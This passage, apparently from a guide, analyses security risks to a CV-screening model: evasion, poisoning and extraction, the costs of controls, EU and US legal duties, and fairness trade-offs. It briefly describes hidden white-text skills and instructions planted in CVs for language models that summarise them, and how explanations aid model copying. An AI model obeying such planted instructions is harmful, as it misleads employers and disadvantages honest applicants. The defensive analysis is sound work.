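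Better defences exist for membership inference, where differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. If two sets of training data differ in one record, the probability that the result falls in any given group of outcomes is at most e^ε times as high for one set as for the other. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding one person's CV could raise a probability of 20% to at most 22.1%. An attacker who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether the CV was in the training data.

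A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. Raff and colleagues consider attacks that expose training data solvable because differential privacy exists, and mention that the US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it. It works best when no record stands out, so they suggest merging rare categories. For example, the CV model's supplier might group all unusual job titles as "other".

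### Changing the system around the model

Raff and colleagues base their advice against robust models for most companies partly on a comparison between an ordinary model and a robust one that is less accurate. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when

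z = A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, replacing it with a robust model is worthwhile only if accuracy falls by no more than 0.95 percentage points, to 94.05%. This limit applies even if the robust model costs nothing extra to train.

For the CV model, a smaller loss of accuracy than this would cancel out the benefit of a robust model, because most attempts to manipulate the current model fail anyway. Of 1,200 applicants who try, 180 succeed. If a robust model stopped all 180 but misjudged an extra 0.31% of the 58,800 honest applicants, it would make about 180 new errors and the employer would gain nothing.

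If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes z = Apr / (1 − p + pr). With r = 10, the robust model in the earlier example could give up 8.7 percentage points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend considering robust models in government, in banking and at companies that supply models to other firms.

In one case study, a robust model was among the few workable options. Researchers found they could get malicious files past Cylance, an antivirus product, by adding text used by programs on its safe list. Home users could buy the product, so anyone could take it apart and study it, and the company couldn't solve the problem by restricting access.

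In most other cases, Raff and colleagues prefer to change the system around the model, for example by limiting access. A supplier can require a payment card or a verified account before anyone queries a model, and can return a decision instead of a score. These measures would make it harder for a trial customer to copy the CV model, but would do less against evasion, since the employer has to accept CVs from strangers. Frequent retraining can also stop an attack from working if it depends on one version of a model, but a false skill on a CV is likely to work on the next version too.

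One suggested defence against poisoning is to add a digital signature to each training record and its label. If someone later alters either, the signature no longer matches. This would expose an intruder who edited the hiring history, but not a dishonest agency, because its false feedback would have a valid signature from the start. However, if each agency signs its own feedback, the employer can tell where every record came from. It could then ask the supplier to remove one agency's records and retrain the model.

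Companies can also check a random sample of a model's outputs. Suppose experts examine 300 randomly chosen CVs and find no manipulation. If 1% of all CVs were manipulated, the chance of finding none would be only about 5% (0.99 to the power of 300), so the true share is probably lower. The check works only if the experts can recognise manipulation.

Human review would have helped with Tay, the chatbot that learned abuse from Twitter users. Raff and colleagues argue that someone should have checked the new data and each updated model before release, and that this would have cost little compared with the damage to Microsoft's reputation. In the Chinese tax fraud, they question whether the office needed facial recognition. Fingerprints would have been harder to fake, and the office could also have registered people in person and given them cryptographic keys to prove their identity.

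Their argument is weaker on poisoning. They rate poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic, with a probability near zero, but this is their own judgement and doesn't fit an employer whose agencies contribute training data. They still advise companies to include model robustness in their long-term plans, because they expect attacks on the model to become the easiest remaining route as companies improve their ordinary security.

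### Choosing a control for the CV model

Evasion costs the employer 27,000 euros a year and leads to 180 wrongful advances, meaning interviews that applicants get by manipulating the model. The employer suspects that many of these applicants use text that the model reads but a recruiter can't see, such as a list of skills in white letters or tiny print. It could convert each page of a CV into an image and read it with character recognition, so that the model receives only the text a human would see. It assumes this would cut the success rate of evasion from 15% to 3% and cost 10,000 euros a year.

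| | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Success rate | 15% | 3% |
| Wrongful advances | 180 | 36 |
| Cost of wasted interviews | €27,000 | €5,400 |
| Cost of the control | €0 | €10,000 |
| Total | €27,000 | €15,400 |

The control prevents 144 wrongful advances to interview a year and frees those interviews for other applicants. This saves 21,600 euros in wasted interviews, or 11,600 after the cost of the control.

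The employer has yet to test its assumption that the control would cut the success rate to 3%, but the control would be worth buying even if it worked much less well. It pays for itself if it prevents at least 67 wrongful advances, which means cutting the success rate to about 9.4%. If the control stops only hidden text, it breaks even when hidden text accounts for at least 37% of successful manipulation. The employer's assumption implies 80%. The employer can check the actual share by comparing the text in past CV files with the text visible on the page.

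NIST classes this as input validation (SI-10), and the employer can run it on its own server without waiting for the supplier. The employer should first analyse the impact of the change (CM-4), because character recognition makes mistakes and could lower the scores of honest applicants whose CVs have unusual layouts. Character recognition would also remove instructions hidden in white text for a language model that summarises CVs, although an applicant could still write instructions in visible text.

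Recruiters could also read the top 6,000 CVs before any invitations go out. At three minutes per CV and 40 euros an hour, this would cost 12,000 euros. It might be a reasonable alternative to character recognition, since a recruiter would notice that a high-scoring CV lists few skills. If added to character recognition, it could save at most the remaining 5,400 euros, so the employer would need a reason other than money to pay for both.

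The employer could also stop using the model and read all 60,000 CVs by hand. This would take 3,000 hours and cost 120,000 euros, minus what the supplier charges now. The expected loss from evasion, poisoning and leakage together is 82,000 euros a year, so the attacks alone probably don't justify giving up the model.

None of these controls would catch a candidate who lists two false skills in visible text. A recruiter reads the same words that the model processes, so the employer would have to test the skills or ask for proof. Doing that for 6,000 people could easily cost more than the interviews it saved.

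The benefit of a control against poisoning is harder to calculate because the probability is a guess. A control that halved the expected loss of 40,000 euros a year would save 20,000, or anywhere from 5,000 to 100,000 across the employer's range of estimates. Cheap measures that would pay for themselves even at the low end are a sensible place to start. The employer could restrict each agency to its own candidates, check the agencies' feedback against its own staff records, and require the supplier to keep a clean copy of the training data and the last model version that passed its tests.

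## Finding the legal duties that apply to the same model

The CV model processes personal data and helps decide who gets a job, so several laws apply to it. Some of them require security measures whether or not the measures save more than they cost. A real company's security and compliance staff can do much of the work of identifying these duties, but a lawyer should confirm the result.

### Role, use, sector and place

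For each model in the register, the staff need to know the company's role, what it uses the model for, which sector it works in, and where the company and the people affected are located.

The role matters most under the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The employer buys the CV model, so the employer is a deployer of that model. But its own data scientist built the model that ranks staff for internal transfers, so the employer is the provider of that model and has many more duties.

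The recruiter who pastes CVs into a public chatbot could cause a similar problem, because under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's role. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (July 2026) amended the Act to spell out what the original provider must then give the new one, including technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

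A system's use determines whether it is high-risk under the Act. Annex III lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment, which includes software that filters job applications. The employer's spam filter isn't on the list. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only minor tasks, but never one that profiles people, and scoring applicants is almost certainly profiling. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a product, such as a lift.

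Further laws may apply in some sectors, for example to banks and hospitals. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, notes that the AI Act applies globally to companies that place AI on the EU market. An American company supplying the CV model there would therefore have the same duties as a European one.

With these facts, the staff can list each duty, who must meet it, when it starts, and what evidence would show the company has met it.

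### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Its fifth paragraph covers security and names five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples (or model evasion), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for them. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

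Model poisoning here means tampering with pre-trained components, such as a language model that the supplier downloads and builds on. Confidentiality attacks include model extraction and membership inference. A model flaw is a weakness in the model's design or configuration, so it can exist without an attacker. The general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs is wide enough to include prompt injection, which isn't on the list.

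Two phrases are open to dispute. "Where appropriate" means a provider can leave out a measure if it can justify doing so. The second phrase is "unauthorised third parties". A recruitment agency has permission to send feedback, but not false feedback, and a supplier might argue that this makes the agency an authorised user. The better reading is probably that the agency is unauthorised because nobody gave it permission to alter the model's outputs, but the wording is unclear.

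The candidate who listed two false skills is a harder case. The model scores his CV correctly for the words in it, so the supplier could reasonably call this a lie to the employer rather than an attack on the model. Hidden text is much easier to classify as evasion, because the model reads text the recruiter can't see. The employer shouldn't rely on Article 15 to protect it from plain lies.

### When the rules apply

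The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. Deployers' duties for high-risk systems move to the same dates. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the postponement covers AI used in employment, but warns companies not to treat the change as a broad pause.

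AI literacy is one duty that already applies. Under the amended Article 4, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the employer, this could mean teaching recruiters what hidden text looks like.

The European Parliament and Council explain that providers can also keep supplying a type of system already on the market without new obligations, as long as its design stays the same. If the design changes significantly after the cut-off date, the full rules apply.

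The CV model is already in use, and its supplier retrains it every year. It is unclear whether this retraining counts as a significant change. The original Act treats the term as equivalent to "substantial modification", which roughly means a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). But a model that predates the rules never had such an assessment. The supplier could argue that retraining changes the parameters but not the design. This would be harder to argue if the supplier replaced the whole model with a different kind.

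So in 2028 the employer might still be using a model that Article 15 doesn't cover. The employer can guard against this by having the supplier agree in the contract to meet Article 15's requirements by a fixed date, whether or not they legally apply to the model.

### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15(5) doesn't explain what an adequate measure is. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to fill this gap, and in May 2026 they sent a draft, prEN 18282, to their national members for comment. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), first has the provider describe the system's circumstances and assets, identify its vulnerabilities and threats, and decide which risks are relevant. The provider then selects measures from a grid with a subclause for each combination of the Act's five problems and the five kinds of measure.

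For a dishonest agency that sends false feedback, one row of the grid might look like this:

| Kind of measure | Possible measure against data poisoning |
|---|---|
| Prevent | Each agency can send feedback only on its own candidates |
| Detect | The employer compares the feedback with its staff records |
| Respond | The supplier stops the next retraining and blocks the agency's account |
| Resolve | The supplier removes the agency's records and retrains from a clean copy |
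| Control | No agency may supply more than a tenth of the feedback |

The last label is confusing because security staff call all five of these "controls". In the draft, the general term is "measure", and a "control" is only a measure that limits or manages the consequences of an attack over time. A company that copies the draft's headings into its own documents should replace the word "control".

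Threats to generative models, which include prompt injection, have a subclause of their own, about a page long, outside the grid.

The clause on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises that combine attacks. It has subclauses on the events that trigger a test, what the tester assumes an attacker knows, and acceptance criteria. The subclause on attacker knowledge should help with the disagreement over what "white-box" means. The documentation clause covers circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests, and the provider's instructions to users. A customer could use these headings as a checklist of what to request.

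CEN-CENELEC acknowledge that the draft can't guarantee protection against every attack. If a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft also excludes conventional security, so the flaw in the employer's PDF library would fall under other standards, even if an attacker could use it to reach the training data.

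The draft also does little to bring attacks on models into a company's wider security programme. Its advice to include AI in the information security management system appears only in Annex B, an informative annex that contains recommendations but no requirements. A supplier could therefore conform to the standard while a few specialists handled the whole subject separately from the security department. The draft does link the risks it covers to risk management for the AI system itself, but this is a different process from the company's own risk management.

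The comment period is over, and in Germany it ended on 15 July 2026, according to the German standards body's entry for the draft, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result of the enquiry, and *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the standards-tracking website StandICT.eu, still lists the document as a draft.

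The final text may differ little from the draft. To speed up work on AI standards, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the usual formal vote when an enquiry has a positive outcome. They then deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If they take this route with prEN 18282, the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman also asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

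### Presumption of conformity

A finished standard would still not have its full legal effect until the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a system that meets the standard would have a presumption of conformity: authorities would presume that it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers, and anyone who disagreed would have to show why. Providers may use other methods, but they then have to show that the system meets those requirements without this presumption.

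This has already happened with another standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286, which covers quality management for AI providers, as the first published standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a decision in the Official Journal. The CV model's supplier can therefore get the presumption for its quality management, but not yet for the model's resistance to attack. If the supplier advertises "compliance with prEN 18282" today, the claim is useful technical evidence but has no special legal status.

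The presumption would cover only the provider's system, not the employer's use of it, and it wouldn't extend to data protection or discrimination law. It also doesn't mean that anyone outside the provider has tested the system. Among the stand-alone high-risk uses, only biometric systems may need an independent body's assessment, so suppliers of recruitment software assess their own products.

### Other EU laws that cover the same model

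The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, and the AI Act does not change it. Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, including regular tests of whether the measures work. This duty applies to both the employer, which decides why and how to use the applicants' data, and the supplier, which processes the data for the employer. Membership inference matters here because it can reveal that somebody applied for a job. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting that data out of it is insignificant. A supplier that calls its model anonymous should therefore be able to produce the results of testing it against such attacks.

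Evasion fits the GDPR less well, and ISO/IEC 27001 poorly, because a false CV doesn't expose or alter anyone else's data. An employer with excellent data security could still have no defence against hidden text.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. The new Article 42(3) of the AI Act repeats that law's rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions. The manufacturer has to show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so good passwords and prompt patches alone wouldn't be enough. The rule doesn't cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

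This route is probably unavailable for the CV model, because the employer gets the model as a cloud service and the Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing only when it is part of a product. It would probably be available for a version installed on the employer's own servers. Standards for the Act are also only beginning to appear, with the first published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

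NIS2, the EU's directive on the security of important organisations, applies according to sector and size. It covers a large hospital group but normally not a furniture maker. Covered organisations must manage risks to the systems they use in their operations, which would include recruitment software. The directive doesn't mention attacks on learned models, but it requires organisations to consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier, and it requires senior management to approve and oversee the security measures. A hospital's security team can cite both duties when it asks for a budget or for a supplier's test results. The details depend on each country's law.

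For financial companies, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) replaces NIS2's rules on risk management and reporting. If a bank used the CV model, it would have to list the contract in a register of technology suppliers and make sure it included certain terms on data security and help with incidents. DORA adds rights to inspect and audit the supplier when the service supports a critical or important function. CV screening probably doesn't, but a model that blocks fraudulent payments probably does, so the bank could have stronger legal rights over the fraud model's supplier than over the CV model's.

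Banks may also have to follow model-risk rules, which supervisors wrote mainly to catch errors in models rather than attacks on them. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, for example, expects banks that use internal models to calculate their capital to keep an inventory of all their models and have independent staff validate them. Those staff could add an evasion test to their usual checks with little extra work.

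### Where one control can serve several laws

Restricting each recruitment agency to its own candidates helps to prevent data poisoning, as Article 15(5) requires of the supplier. It also protects the integrity of personal data under the GDPR and is the kind of access control that NIS2 and DORA require. One access list, with the date of its last review, could serve as evidence under all four laws. A membership inference test could help the supplier show compliance with both Article 15 and the GDPR.

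Using the same controls and evidence for several laws works less well when the laws protect against different things. Encrypting the training data counts towards compliance with the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, but it doesn't stop an agency with a valid password from submitting false feedback. An evasion test provides good evidence under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but very little about whether personal data is safe. If a company marks one control as meeting every law that mentions "security", an auditor may accept the entry even though nobody has dealt with evasion.

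One organisation's control also can't fulfil another's legal duty. The employer's plan to read CVs with character recognition would protect it from hidden text, but the supplier would still have to make the model resilient. Incident reporting also needs separate treatment, because the laws differ in who must report, to whom and how quickly.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general equivalent of Article 15, so American companies mostly have to work out how older security laws apply to their models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which include promising customers security that a company doesn't provide. A supplier that advertised its CV model as "manipulation-proof" would risk such action.

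New York's Department of Financial Services has been more specific. In an October 2024 letter, it told the companies it supervises how its existing cybersecurity regulation applies to AI. Their risk assessments should cover their own use of AI, their suppliers' use of it, and any vulnerabilities that AI applications create. The letter added no new requirements, but the regulation is binding. Companies must certify every year that they complied or acknowledge that they didn't, and a New York insurer that left its models out of its risk assessment would find it hard to certify compliance truthfully.

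### The employer's duties and its contract

For the CV model, the main EU duties look like this:

| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from | Evidence for the employer to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist attacks (AI Act, Article 15) | Supplier | 2 December 2027, with the concession for existing systems | The supplier's test results for the current version |
| Follow the instructions, assign human oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs (AI Act, Article 26) | Employer | Same | Names of trained reviewers, monitoring records, at least six months of logs |
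| Tell applicants that the system is in use (AI Act, Article 26) | Employer | Same | Dated copies of the notice |
| Support AI literacy (AI Act, Article 4) | Both | Now | Training records |
| Secure personal data (GDPR, Article 32) | Both | Now | Access lists, risk assessment, test reports |
| Assess the impact on data protection (GDPR, Article 35) | Employer | Now | The signed assessment |

The AI Act also requires some deployers to assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights, but this applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. A private employer usually doesn't have to do this assessment for recruitment.

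The first row is the awkward one because the employer depends on evidence that only the supplier can produce. The Act partly helps by requiring a provider to state in its instructions for use the level of cybersecurity that it has tested and that customers can expect. But the full technical documentation is for authorities and assessment bodies. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement on information and technical access, but only between the provider and the companies that supply it. Customers have no similar right, so the employer has to negotiate one.

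The contract could require a test report for each of the five problems in Article 15(5), giving the model version, the number of attempts, the number that succeeded and what the tester assumed the attacker knew. It could also let the employer submit its own manipulated CVs to a test copy of the model. The employer has some bargaining power because the GDPR requires a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf to let the customer audit that processing. This audit right may not cover the retraining if the supplier uses the feedback for its own purposes.

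The employer should also get the supplier's written agreement before it introduces character recognition. Deployers have to follow the instructions for use, which might say that the model expects the original PDF. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Converting the CVs before they reach the model probably isn't a substantial modification, but getting the supplier's agreement first could avoid a dispute about it.

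The automatic invitations are a bigger legal problem than the choice of file format. The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people, and rejecting a job applicant is a standard example. If recruiters read only the top 6,000 CVs, the other 54,000 applicants would still be rejected without any human review. Reading every CV would cost 120,000 euros.

A cheaper option is to let rejected applicants ask for a human review. If 2% of them asked, the employer would have 1,080 applications to review, which would cost 2,160 euros at 2 euros per CV. The employer would also need a legal ground for the automated decision, such as the applicant's explicit consent or a convincing argument that it couldn't handle 60,000 applications in any other way.

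## Weighing security against fairness, privacy and explanation

Within its legal duties, the employer still has many choices about its controls, and some of them affect applicants more than the company. A filter that blocks cheats may also reject honest applicants, and an explanation that helps a rejected applicant may also help someone else copy the model. The employer can't make these choices from security ratings alone, because the ratings mostly measure how much an attack would harm the organisation.

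### Harm to the company and harm to people

A manager could use membership inference on an employer's model to find out that one of his staff had applied there. The employer loses nothing unless she finds out and complains, so the attack gets a low risk score, even though she could lose a promotion or her job.

A control can also lower the employer's expected loss while hurting applicants. If the employer rejected every CV with an unusual layout, it would probably stop some hidden text and waste fewer interviews. The risk register would show an improvement, but it would omit the applicants rejected for their layout unless somebody had counted them.

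Companies don't always check for bias. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies used AI in their core business. Six described a conflict between fairness and profitability, and six mentioned a lack of systematic testing for bias. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts, so these counts are weak evidence about companies in general.

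### Where the aims agree

Preventing poisoning usually helps fairness too. If a dishonest recruitment agency places mostly young men, its false feedback could teach the model to prefer CVs like theirs. Limiting the feedback each agency can submit protects older applicants and women as well as the employer.

Some practitioners make this connection themselves. When Grosse and colleagues asked why particular attacks mattered, three of the 69 people who explained why poisoning was relevant to them said it could introduce bias, and three people linked evasion to bias, fairness or ethics. For membership inference, 21 were worried about a data breach and three about breaking regulations such as the GDPR. Few people mentioned fairness, but nobody had prompted them to think about it.

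The same checks can serve both security and fairness. NIST lists bias among the possible effects of a minor configuration change, so an engineer who already tests how a change affects the CV model's security could compare the results for different groups of applicants at the same time.

### Adversarial training and unequal protection

Adversarial training may not protect everyone equally. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. On unaltered photographs, an ordinary model misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. After adversarial training, those rates rose to 34.8% and 6.1%. Under attack, the ordinary model misclassified every cat and car, while the adversarially trained model misclassified 82.7% of cats and 34.3% of cars. Both classes gained some protection, but cars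 gained far more.

The set contains equal numbers of each class, so a shortage of cat images didn't cause the effect. Xu and colleagues explain it with a simplified case in which one class varies more than the other and is therefore harder to recognise. Adversarial training moves the boundary between the classes towards the more varied class, which increases that class's errors and reduces the other's.

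The uneven errors between image classes such as cats and cars could also occur between groups of people, for example when a model screens CVs. Career changers' CVs probably vary more than accountants', so a model trained to resist manipulation might misjudge career changers more often. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) lists several methods that adjust the training for each class. *GF-Score* (2026) offers a way to measure the differences in a finished model without retraining it, which may be more useful to a company that buys its models.

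A more recent experiment does compare groups of people. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models on 45,222 records from a US dataset to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The table gives the results for logistic regression, the simpler of their two models, under their strongest attack. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and for everyone else.

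| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with a fairness limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Men's lead in predictions of high income | 23.9 points | 19.2 points | 9.2 points |
| Men's lead among actual high earners | 14.0 points | 16.1 points | −2.7 points |

Before any attack, the ordinary model's rate of high-income predictions was 19.0 points higher for men than for women. The attack widened this gap to 23.9 points. Adversarial training prevented most of the widening but hardly changed the original gap. The fairness limit halved the gap but lowered balanced accuracy by 4.6 points.

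The last row shows why one fairness measure isn't enough. Among people who actually earned more than $50,000, the model recognised men more often than women without the limit, but women slightly more often with it. The −2.7 is too close to zero to mean much, given the variation between runs. The change was clearer in the other model, a small neural network, where a 9.9-point lead for men became a 9.8-point lead for women.

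For example, suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, with 200 well-qualified people in group A and 100 in group B. If the CV model picks 100 well-qualified people from each group, both groups have a selection rate of 10%. But every well-qualified person in group B gets an interview, compared with only half of those in group A.

The gap also narrowed mostly because men received fewer favourable predictions. On unaltered data, the logistic regression's rate of favourable predictions fell by 8.4 points for men and rose by about 1 point for women.

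The experiment used one old dataset and three runs per setting, and the attacks changed only six numerical fields. Rivas and Frank also cite a 2021 study by Sooksatra and Rivas in which adversarial training increased unfairness, by a different measure, on the same dataset. The employer therefore shouldn't assume that a robust model is either fairer or less fair. It should ask the supplier for error rates by group, with and without an attack.

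### Privacy protection that costs small groups more

Differential privacy can have a similar side effect. The usual method of private training limits how much each example can change the model's parameters and then adds noise. The model learns about a small group from only a few examples, so both steps tend to reduce accuracy more for that group.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differentially private training can reduce accuracy more for groups that are scarce in the training data. In one experiment, they cut the number of handwritten 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. An ordinary model recognised 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s, while a model with differentially private training recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s. They found the same pattern with darker-skinned faces and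 tweets in African-American English, which were also scarce.

Later work confirms the problem, but not on every dataset. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on six datasets. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Choosing the training settings specifically for private training narrowed the gap on three datasets but removed the added unfairness on only one. Trying many settings also leaks a little information about the training data.

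One of the six datasets covers employment and groups people by whether they have difficulty seeing. Private training didn't significantly widen the accuracy gap between these groups, but it did widen the gap in their error rates, which a supplier that reported only accuracy would have missed. Better settings didn't improve any of the fairness measures on this dataset.

Grouping unusual job titles as "other" helps to hide individuals in the training data, but the CV model could then no longer distinguish a ship's engineer from a circus performer, even if the job needed an engineer.

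### Explanations that help attackers

The candidate with three years' experience and three of the advertised skills scored 0.43 when the cut-off was still 0.6. A helpful explanation would tell him that two more skills would have got him an interview. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a change that would have led to a different decision. It would help an honest applicant decide what to study, but a dishonest one could use it to choose which skills to falsely claim on his CV.

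Explanations can also help someone copy a model. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one study, researchers copied an image classifier to 95% accuracy with 10 queries that returned gradients, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted class. In another, 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals produced a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. For a linear formula, such as the one for z in the toy CV model, a single gradient reveals every weight.

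Explanations can also make membership inference easier. In *Explanations Leak*, Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) attacked a model trained on brain readings and found that counterfactual explanations raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. The attack found more of the training records, but when it identified a record as training data, it was hardly more likely to be right (71%, up from 70%). With differential privacy at one setting, explanations raised the attack's accuracy from 27% to 79%. The size of that increase is hard to interpret because 27% is worse than a coin toss, but explanations clearly weakened the protection.

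An explanation may also reveal details from the applicant's CV. Suppose a rejection letter tells an applicant that, compared with the average, her experience raised her z value by 0.8 and her skills lowered it by 0.5. Someone who intercepts the letter can calculate that she has six years' experience and two skills if they know the model's weights (0.4 for experience and 0.5 for skills) and the averages (four years and three skills). Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend treating stored explanations as sensitive data, with limits on access, sharing and storage time.

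These risks don't mean that the employer should refuse to explain its decisions. Oksuz and colleagues conclude that no type of explanation is always unsafe, and some of the attacks they reviewed did little better than chance. In one study, defences such as adding noise to explanations cut membership leakage by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. Those tests used images, and a defence against membership inference may not prevent copying. Withholding explanations isn't complete protection either, because attackers can sometimes produce their own from a model's predictions.

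After filling the interview places, the employer could give each applicant a single explanation that uses words instead of exact numbers. "You listed fewer of the required skills than most people we invited" is useful to the applicant and reveals little to an attacker. It may not be enough for someone who wants to challenge the decision, so the person who reviews the case should see the full details.

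### Logs that contain applicants' data

To catch people who probe a model, a company has to record what they send. NIST suggests that monitoring tools track all activity associated with a model in use. For the employer, this could mean keeping a second copy of every CV. If it kept the copies for six months, the log would hold about 30,000 people's CVs at any time, giving attackers another place to steal them from.

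The employer could instead store a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. A fingerprint shows when someone uploads the same file twice, but not when they upload 20 slightly different versions, as an attacker looking for a weakness probably would. Counting the uploads from each account would catch that without storing the text.

More detailed logs might not catch many more attackers. Oksuz and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their queries over several accounts, and that an attack with few queries can look like normal use. Most of the risk of someone copying the model comes from the supplier's trial customers anyway. The supplier could require those customers to use invented CVs, which it could log in full with little loss of privacy.

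### A filter that rejects honest applicants

*ResumeShield* (2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real CVs in which around 1% contained hidden instructions for a language model. Given this figure, an employer might want to automatically reject any CV that a filter flags as possibly manipulated.

Suppose the filter catches all 1,200 applicants who try to manipulate the CV model and wrongly flags only 1% of the 58,800 honest ones. It then rejects 1,788 people, of whom 588, about a third, are honest. It prevents at most 180 other honest applicants from losing their interviews to someone who cheated.

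Most of the 588 honest applicants wrongly filtered out would not have got an interview. With 6,000 places for 58,800 honest applicants, about 10% would have succeeded, so if the mistakes fall evenly, about 60 honest people would lose an interview because of the filter, fewer than the 180 who now lose one to cheats. But if more than 31% of the 588 would have succeeded, the filter would take interviews from more honest people than the cheats did. This could happen if it tends to reject CVs that list many of the required skills, since the strongest candidates have such CVs.

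The mistakes might also fall more heavily on one group. Scanning software often adds a layer of invisible text so that people can search a document, and a filter could mistake this for cheating. Suppose the filter wrongly rejects 1% of honest applicants overall. If 5% of honest applicants send scanned CVs and they make up half of those wrongly rejected, the filter rejects 10% of that group and about 0.5% of everyone else.

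Reading only the visible text avoids most of this harm because the employer doesn't have to accuse anyone, and on the employer's assumptions it still prevents 144 of the 180 wrongful advances. *ResumeShield* takes a similar approach for language models by removing hidden text and keeping the applicant's words separate from the model's instructions. The employer could also use a filter and have a recruiter read the flagged CVs. Reading 1,788 CVs at 2 euros each would cost about 3,600 euros, plus the price of the filter.

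However, character recognition may misread photographed pages, pale text, unusual layouts and names with uncommon accent marks, so some honest applicants could still lose out. It would also drop the hidden descriptions that some people add to charts for screen-reader users.

The employer can check for these problems without using anyone's personal data by writing 100 fictional CVs and scoring five versions of each: a plain document, a two-column document, a scan, a phone photo and a copy with an accented name. The qualifications are the same in all five versions, so any consistent difference in scores comes from the format or the name. The employer could then compare the old and new scores of real CVs that have no hidden text, to see who would lose an interview.

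Applicants could also help if the upload page showed them the text the software had read. However, someone should compare any corrections with the original document, because an applicant could otherwise use the correction box to add text he would previously have hidden.

### Ways to settle a conflict

Good design can reduce these conflicts, but some will remain. One way to resolve them is to set limits that apply regardless of the potential savings. For example, the employer might decide that software alone will never reject anyone for suspected cheating. Such a rule is easy to check, and it protects small groups whose losses would barely affect a total.

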